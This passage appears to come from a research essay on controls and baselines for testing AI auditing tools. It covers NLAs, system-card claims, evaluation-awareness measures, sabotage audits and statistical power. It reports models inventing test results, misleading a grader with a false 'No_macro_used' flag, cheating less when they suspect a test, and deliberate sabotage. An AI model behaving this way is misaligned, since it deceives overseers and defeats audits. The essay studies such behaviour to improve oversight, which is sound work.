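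The main training did remove plainly irrelevant material. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to all of Claude's guesses, that sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. The experiment used one small model and little data. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 is more reliable, but while 64% of its claims about a text's theme were plausible, only 24% of its claims about details were.

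Lek and colleagues found similar problems in four NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the NLAs' claims. One description gave three different wrong names for a performer whose real name appeared in the text. Some unsupported claims might be true of the model's internal processing, which this measure can't assess.

But the descriptions also contained information about the particular case. Lek and colleagues asked a language model questions such as who lent a book to whom, giving it either the right description or one for a closely related text with a different answer. Before the main training, the right description made the correct answer roughly two to three times as probable as the wrong description did. A few hundred training steps later, the ratio was between about three and eleven. NLAs therefore do more than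 repeat generic guesses about a topic, although an auditor with the source text could answer these questions without an NLA.

A direct control would give one group of auditors the NLA's descriptions and another group Claude's guesses about the same passages. If both groups did equally well, the activations would have added nothing to the guesses the NLA started from.

### Knowing the form of the answer

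A good prior can also concern the form of an answer instead of its content. In *Pando*, Zhong and colleagues include a program that has no access to the target model's internals but correctly assumes that the hidden rule is a decision tree with one to four levels. It generates 200,000 candidate trees, discards any that disagree with the ten labelled examples, and predicts each new input by a vote among the rest. Because the program uses examples, it isn't a prior-only baseline, but it shows what a correct assumption adds to them.

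The table gives the results for models that offer no reasons, including the F1 score for finding the right fields.

| Method, using the same ten examples | Correct predictions | Field F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the answer of the most similar example | 65.1% | Not measured |
| Language-model auditor, examples only | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Tree search | 77.1% | 68.0% |
| Language-model auditor with gradients | 77.9% | 73.6% |
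| Language-model auditor with relevance patching | 79.7% | 78.4% |

Tree search beats copying the most similar example by 12 points and comes within a point of the auditor with gradients. On models trained to give false reasons, it scores 78.5%, slightly ahead of gradients and almost level with relevance patching. The language-model auditor's instructions don't mention decision trees, so some of the uplift from gradients might disappear if they did. Zhong and colleagues didn't test that. They also didn't test a tree search guided by gradients, which looks promising because both gradient methods identify the relevant fields better than tree search does.

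Few real auditors would know in advance that a hidden behaviour depends on at most four conditions. If it depended on five, the search would never consider the true rule.

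## What published audits compare against, and what controls an audit needs

In an experiment, researchers can give a tool to some auditors and withhold it from others. A developer auditing a model before release has less reason to do this, because it is looking for problems with the model rather than testing its tools. It publishes the findings in a system card, which describes a new model's abilities and safety tests. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had experimented with activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools. Anthropic also uses NLAs in its later cards.

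### Claims in system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, describes a process in which behavioural monitoring first flagged some transcripts as concerning. A Claude-based investigator then read them with an NLA, looking for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. Claude grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed the groups.

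Anthropic lists ten patterns, such as leaving out a caveat the model considers important, or presenting an action as user-approved when it was not. It doesn't report how often each pattern occurred or what an investigator without the NLA would have found in the same transcripts. The investigator read only flagged transcripts, so we can't rule out that the patterns might be equally common in ordinary ones.

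In one of the card's two worked examples, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game, produced two strategies and reported that the second had won decisively in its runs. It had no means of running code. The NLA descriptions included the phrase "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". An auditor could tell from the transcript alone that no runs had taken place. The NLA may add evidence that the model represented its statement as false, which would make the statement a lie rather than the result of confusion. A good control would be to apply the NLA to sessions in which the model honestly reported tests it had run, and count how often those descriptions also mention invention.

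In the other example, the model spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become dependent on it. It behaved well, but the NLA descriptions included "reward-model scoring example", although nobody in the conversation had mentioned grading. This is a better case for crediting the NLA. But much later in the transcript, the model's visible reasoning briefly considered whether the scenario was a roleplay or a consistency test, so someone who read that far would have had reason to suspect something similar.

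In a public summary, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that NLAs "revealed" that Claude Mythos Preview was thinking about how to avoid detection when it cheated on a training task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe what is apparently the same episode more cautiously. The task prohibited macros, but the model used one and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA descriptions suggest that the model saw the variable as a way to mislead a grader. But anyone reading the script could see that the variable was inaccurate and easily guess that it was meant to fool a checker. Showing that the NLA did more than corroborate that guess would require a comparison with reading the script alone.

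Some claims concern rates rather than single cases. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* reports that Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in the activations for about 5% of sampled training episodes. Speculation about satisfying a grader in unintended ways appeared in the model's written reasoning in only about 0.1%. This fiftyfold gap is misleading because a model can be aware of a grader without trying to exploit it. The rate of exploitative awareness in the activations was about 0.5%, and Anthropic considered some of those cases benign. A false-alarm rate of 0.4% would be enough to produce the remaining gap.

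| Claim | Comparison given | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 knew that its test results were invented | None | How often the NLA suggests invention when the results are real |
| Mythos 5.1 treated a conversation as a graded exercise | The conversation, which never mentions grading | Whether a reader would have suspected a test |
| Mythos Preview tried to mislead a grader | The model's output, which does not state this aim | Whether a reader of the script would have guessed it |
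| Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of episodes | The rate of gaming in its written reasoning | The verbaliser's false-alarm rate |
| Mythos 5.2 scored high for evaluation awareness on 43% of audit transcripts | Rates of 32% to 36% for three earlier models | Whether a judge without the tools would have seen the same rise |

The last row comes from cheema's account of the Mythos 5.2 card. The comparison with earlier models helps track changes, but it doesn't measure uplift. The rise could also have occurred because the newer model was easier to interpret with the tools.

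Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, write that most case studies in system cards have no transcript-reading baseline, so it is usually impossible to tell how much evidence the tools added. They still defend using the tools, because corroboration has some value and because auditors often choose cases in which the output is unusually specific or surprising. Such output may be more informative than the average output in the paper's CHIVE benchmark. They conclude that their null result neither validates nor invalidates the use of these tools in system cards, and that causal claims based on tool output are only suggestive evidence for now.

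That position is reasonable, but a control is more necessary when cases are chosen for being surprising, because the relevant false-alarm rate is the one among the most striking outputs.

### Evaluation awareness with controls

The best-controlled of these claims is that NLAs can detect evaluation awareness that a model doesn't put into words. Nobody can observe what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their measure rose and fell across situations as the belief should.

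The researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. They flagged a transcript if a grading model found evaluation awareness in any of its 50 descriptions. Two of them also labeled 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97%.

Their first control was ordinary use, where 2 of 50 transcripts were flagged, a noise floor of about 4%. With only 50 transcripts, the true noise floor could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never wrote that it was being tested. The 26% on SWE-bench Verified is well above the noise floor's range, but a rate of 6% or 7% on another evaluation would fall within it.

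The noise floor also depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. If false alarms are independent, a rate of 4% per transcript with 50 tokens sampled means about 0.08% per description. Sampling 100 tokens would then raise the floor to nearly 8%. An ordinary-use control therefore has to use the same number of tokens as the audit.

For the second control, the researchers steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness. They derived the steering direction by comparing the model's activations on two matched prompts, only one of which stated that the model was being tested. On all six evaluations, steering towards awareness raised the NLA measure and steering away lowered it. This shows that the NLA can detect the concept when researchers put it into the activations, but it is weaker evidence about what the model represents without steering.

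In the third control, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made in the lab. The NLA measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within noise. A separate Claude grader also often judged the rewritten prompts more realistic. Reading the text is therefore enough to detect at least part of the change, and this control can't show that the NLA adds anything to reading the text.

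The controls make it hard to dismiss the measure as noise, but they also exposed a failure. In an evaluation that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than a grader looking for written statements of suspicion. This is probably because 50 random tokens from a response of several thousand usually missed the relevant passage, but even tokens next to such statements gave no sign of awareness.

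### Cheaper ways to detect the same thing

An auditor could ask the model whether a transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer an NLA. When asked, the model may draw conclusions that it had not drawn while responding, and a deceptive model may not answer honestly. Both are good reasons for caution, but they don't show that asking works worse in practice. According to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 could tell evaluations from real deployment data with 79% accuracy when asked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that linear probes are another candidate. To compare the methods, researchers could run all of them on the same steered and rewritten transcripts, together with a separate language model that reads only the text.

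None of these methods measures whether the awareness affects behaviour, which is cheema's main complaint about the Mythos 5.2 card. A black-box experiment can test this directly, without access to the model's internals. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a test environment that tempts models to cheat and added one line to the prompt, saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers one environment, and peralice calls the work tentative.

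Researchers can also measure the effect by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested. In Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.8, this moderately increased cooperation with misuse and several kinds of dishonesty. Anthropic did use a sham control here, suppressing meaningless directions as well. One of them reduced the model's written statements of awareness about as much as the real directions did. Without the sham, Anthropic could easily have credited the reduction from the real directions to their meaning.

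### Saboteurs and benign models

An audit also needs to avoid accusing benign models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested this at Anthropic with five versions of an internal Claude model. They trained three to sabotage work at the company, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. The other two were benign. Both had extra knowledge of Anthropic's internal work, and one had also been given documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave.

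The testing agent Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who didn't know which of the five models were saboteurs then had two hours to classify them, and got every one right. The researcher was more than 97% sure about the saboteurs and gave each benign model less than a 50% chance of being a saboteur.

Working alone, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always noted the sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed unrelated bad behaviour. The human auditor recovered the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

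Without the benign models, an auditor could have scored perfectly by calling every model a saboteur. Including them also changed the result for the automated agent. Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved much better than any of the five models. But the two benign models also scored significantly worse than the released version, so an agent using that comparison would probably have accused them too. Benign models are therefore most useful when they were trained similarly to the faulty ones, apart from the fault.

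Five models are too few to estimate an error rate. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would classify all five correctly 1 time in 32, and someone who knew that exactly three were saboteurs and guessed which ones would do so 1 time in 10. With no false alarms on two benign models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 78% at the 95% confidence level. Researchers would need to test 29 benign models with no false alarms to bring that limit below 10%.

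This audit used no interpretability tool. Since the human auditor got a perfect score from the transcripts, a tool could not have improved the classification, though it might have saved time. A tool could help more with models that sabotage by quietly doing worse work, which Treutlein and colleagues expect to be much harder to catch.

### Control groups in drug trials

Drug regulators had to choose what to compare treatments with long before AI auditors faced a similar choice. The international guideline ICH E10, *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), distinguishes five kinds of control group, and each has a counterpart in studies of auditing tools.

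| Control group in a drug trial | Counterpart in an audit study |
|---|---|
| Patients who receive no treatment | Auditors with transcripts and good prompting |
| Patients who receive a placebo | Auditors who also have a sham tool |
| Patients who receive a different dose | Auditors who may use the tool more or less often |
| Patients who receive an established treatment | Auditors with the best simple method |
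| Patients from outside the trial, such as those in old records | Scores from an earlier audit or an earlier model |

The guideline advises caution about outside controls, because the control patients may differ from the treated ones in ways nobody recorded. It describes such controls as suitable mainly when the effect is dramatic and the course of the disease is predictable. Comparing Mythos 5.2 with earlier models has the same weakness, because the models may also differ in ways nobody recorded.

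ICH E10 also explains why a study shouldn't use an established treatment as its only control. If a new drug and an old one do equally well, either both worked or neither did. Adding a placebo group is the most direct way to show that a trial has what the guideline calls assay sensitivity, the ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Likewise, if auditors with an NLA and auditors with keyword search both identify 40% of hidden behaviours, researchers need the transcript-only score to know whether either method helped.

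Assay sensitivity matters just as much when an audit's result is reassuring. Anthropic concluded that none of the ten patterns in Mythos 5.1 indicated significant misalignment. How reassuring that is depends on what the same procedure would have found in a misaligned model. Anthropic's behavioural audit was tested this way on the three saboteurs. Running the NLA investigator on them and on the benign models would provide the same test for the NLA.

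### A protocol

These steps apply to a study of whether a tool helps auditors find hidden behaviours:

1. Write down the claim, including the score, the number of guesses each auditor may submit and the smallest uplift that would justify the tool's cost.
2. Before anyone opens the tool, collect and date the guesses of people who know only the task, then of people who have also read the transcripts.
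3. Assign auditors at random to transcripts only, transcripts with a sham tool, transcripts with the best simple method, or transcripts with the real tool.
4. Give every arm the same total budget of time, computing power and attempts. Auditors without a tool can spend what they save on more questions.
5. Mix in benign models, and don't tell the auditors how many there are.
6. Remove all signs of the tool from the auditors' conclusions before grading them by rules fixed in advance.
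7. Compare the arms separately on each target model, then average the differences.

The grader should be blinded to which arm produced each report, because a report that quotes activations may seem more rigorous than one that quotes conversations, even if both reach the same wrong conclusion. Auditors can submit their conclusion as a single sentence, with the evidence in a separate file. A second grader can check the evidence later, since a correct guess without support is less useful to a developer.

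Researchers can use a sham tool more easily with AI agents than with human auditors. Each run starts with no memory of earlier ones, so an agent given the sham can't compare its output with the real tool's. Researchers can also give both arms identical instructions and record how often the agent calls the tool and cites its output.

An agent may still notice output swapped in from another target model. For planted behaviours, a better control may be to run the target's transcripts through the original model, from before the behaviour was planted, and give the auditor descriptions of that model's activations. These descriptions would fit the conversation but carry no information from the altered weights, so any advantage for the real tool would come from what the target's internals add to the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLAs transfer well between versions of a model,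 though they did not study this carefully, so one NLA might serve for both conditions. If it described the original model less accurately, the comparison would favour the real tool.

This sham can be too strict for some purposes. If the original model's activations help an auditor notice something in a long transcript, that is a real benefit of using an NLA, but the subtraction removes it. Comparing against the transcript-only arm shows whether the benefit exists.

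### How many runs and how many models

Most studies of auditing tools are looking for a small difference. The number of independent runs needed in each arm is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

| Success rates | Runs needed in each arm |
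|---|---|
| 45% and 50% | About 1,560 |
| 45% and 55% | About 390 |
| 45% and 65% | About 93 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. In the earlier invented example, detecting the real tool's 6-point lead over the placebo (56% against 50%) would take about 1,080 runs in each arm.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated runs on one target model are not. A tool that suits one hidden behaviour will tend to do well in every run on that behaviour. More runs would measure the tool's performance on that behaviour precisely but provide little evidence of how it would perform on others.

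Suppose a tool's true uplift varies between behaviours with a standard deviation of 20 points. AuditBench has 14 behaviours, so even with unlimited runs on each, the standard error of the average uplift across new behaviours of the same kind would be 20/√14, or about 5.3 points. An average uplift of 5 points would be indistinguishable from zero, and researchers would need about 126 different behaviours to detect it reliably.

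The table shows what this means for a fixed budget of 896 runs per arm, as in AuditBench. It assumes that both arms use the same behaviours and that the variance between runs on a single behaviour is 0.2.

| Different behaviours | Runs on each | Standard error of the average uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 64 | 5.7 points |
| 56 | 16 | 3.4 points |
| 224 | 4 | 2.5 points |

So it is usually better to add behaviours than runs, although someone has to plant each behaviour and check that it took hold, which can take more work than running the auditor again. Four versions of one behaviour, as in AuditBench, are better than one version but provide less evidence than four unrelated behaviours. Researchers who can't add more behaviours can still make a precise claim about the ones they tested, provided they don't present it as a claim about hidden behaviours in general.

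### When money is short

Recording guesses takes almost no effort, so even the smallest study can include it. The next priority is the transcript-only arm with the strongest available prompting, because it matches the choice a developer faces.

Researchers can avoid running a separate simple-method arm by giving every participant the simple method and only some of them the tool. ICH E10 describes a similar design, the add-on trial, in which all patients receive the standard treatment and some also receive the new drug. This design tests whether the tool adds anything to the simple method, but not whether the tool could replace it.

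If the only question is whether to buy the tool, the sham arm can wait until the real tool has shown some uplift. It becomes essential when someone claims that the content of the tool's output caused the uplift. It is also useful after a disappointing result, because a sham that lowers scores would suggest that the tool distracts auditors from better evidence.

Any study whose auditors decide whether a model is safe should keep its benign models. There can be few at first, as in the sabotage audit, but an audit with no false alarms on two benign models doesn't prove that the false-alarm rate is low.

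### When nobody knows the right answer

A real audit has no planted behaviour to find, so researchers can't calculate a success rate. They can still make several of the same comparisons.

One control is to have a second investigator read the same transcripts without the tool and list any findings before seeing the first investigator's. Karvonen and colleagues suggest separating what is visible in a transcript from what only the tool showed, and two independent lists would do this more reliably than one investigator's memory. In the browser game, for example, both lists would probably include the invented test results, but only the investigator using the NLA could cite internal evidence that the model knew they were invented.

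That internal evidence needs its own control. The developer could show a judge the flagged transcripts, sometimes with their real NLA descriptions and sometimes with descriptions from similar transcripts, without revealing which were real. If the judge found "awareness of wrongdoing" about as often with the wrong descriptions, the finding would depend on the transcript or the judge's expectations. Unflagged transcripts from ordinary use would provide a background rate for comparison, as in the study of evaluation awareness.

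The developer can also turn a claim about belief into a prediction about behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues quote a system card's claim that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". If that belief explains the bypass, the model should stop when the prompt clearly forbids bypassing permissions. If it carries on, the claim is much less reassuring. If it stops, the result is less conclusive, because the new sentence might have made the model more cautious in general. The experiment therefore needs a control edit of similar length and tone that doesn't mention permissions. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a clean experiment of this kind is often difficult to design.

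There may be no safe way to test some claims, such as how a model would act if it were certain that nobody was watching. A developer can still publish the tool's reading as a lead, along with the tool's record on checkable questions, the guesses the developer's staff wrote down beforehand, and how often the tool produces similar readings in ordinary use.

An urgent investigation does not have to wait for these controls. If an NLA description leads an auditor to a dangerous behaviour and a direct test confirms it, the developer should fix the behaviour whether or not someone else would have found it. Developers need the controls when they cite the tool as a reason to trust a model, or the discovery as evidence that the tool is reliable.
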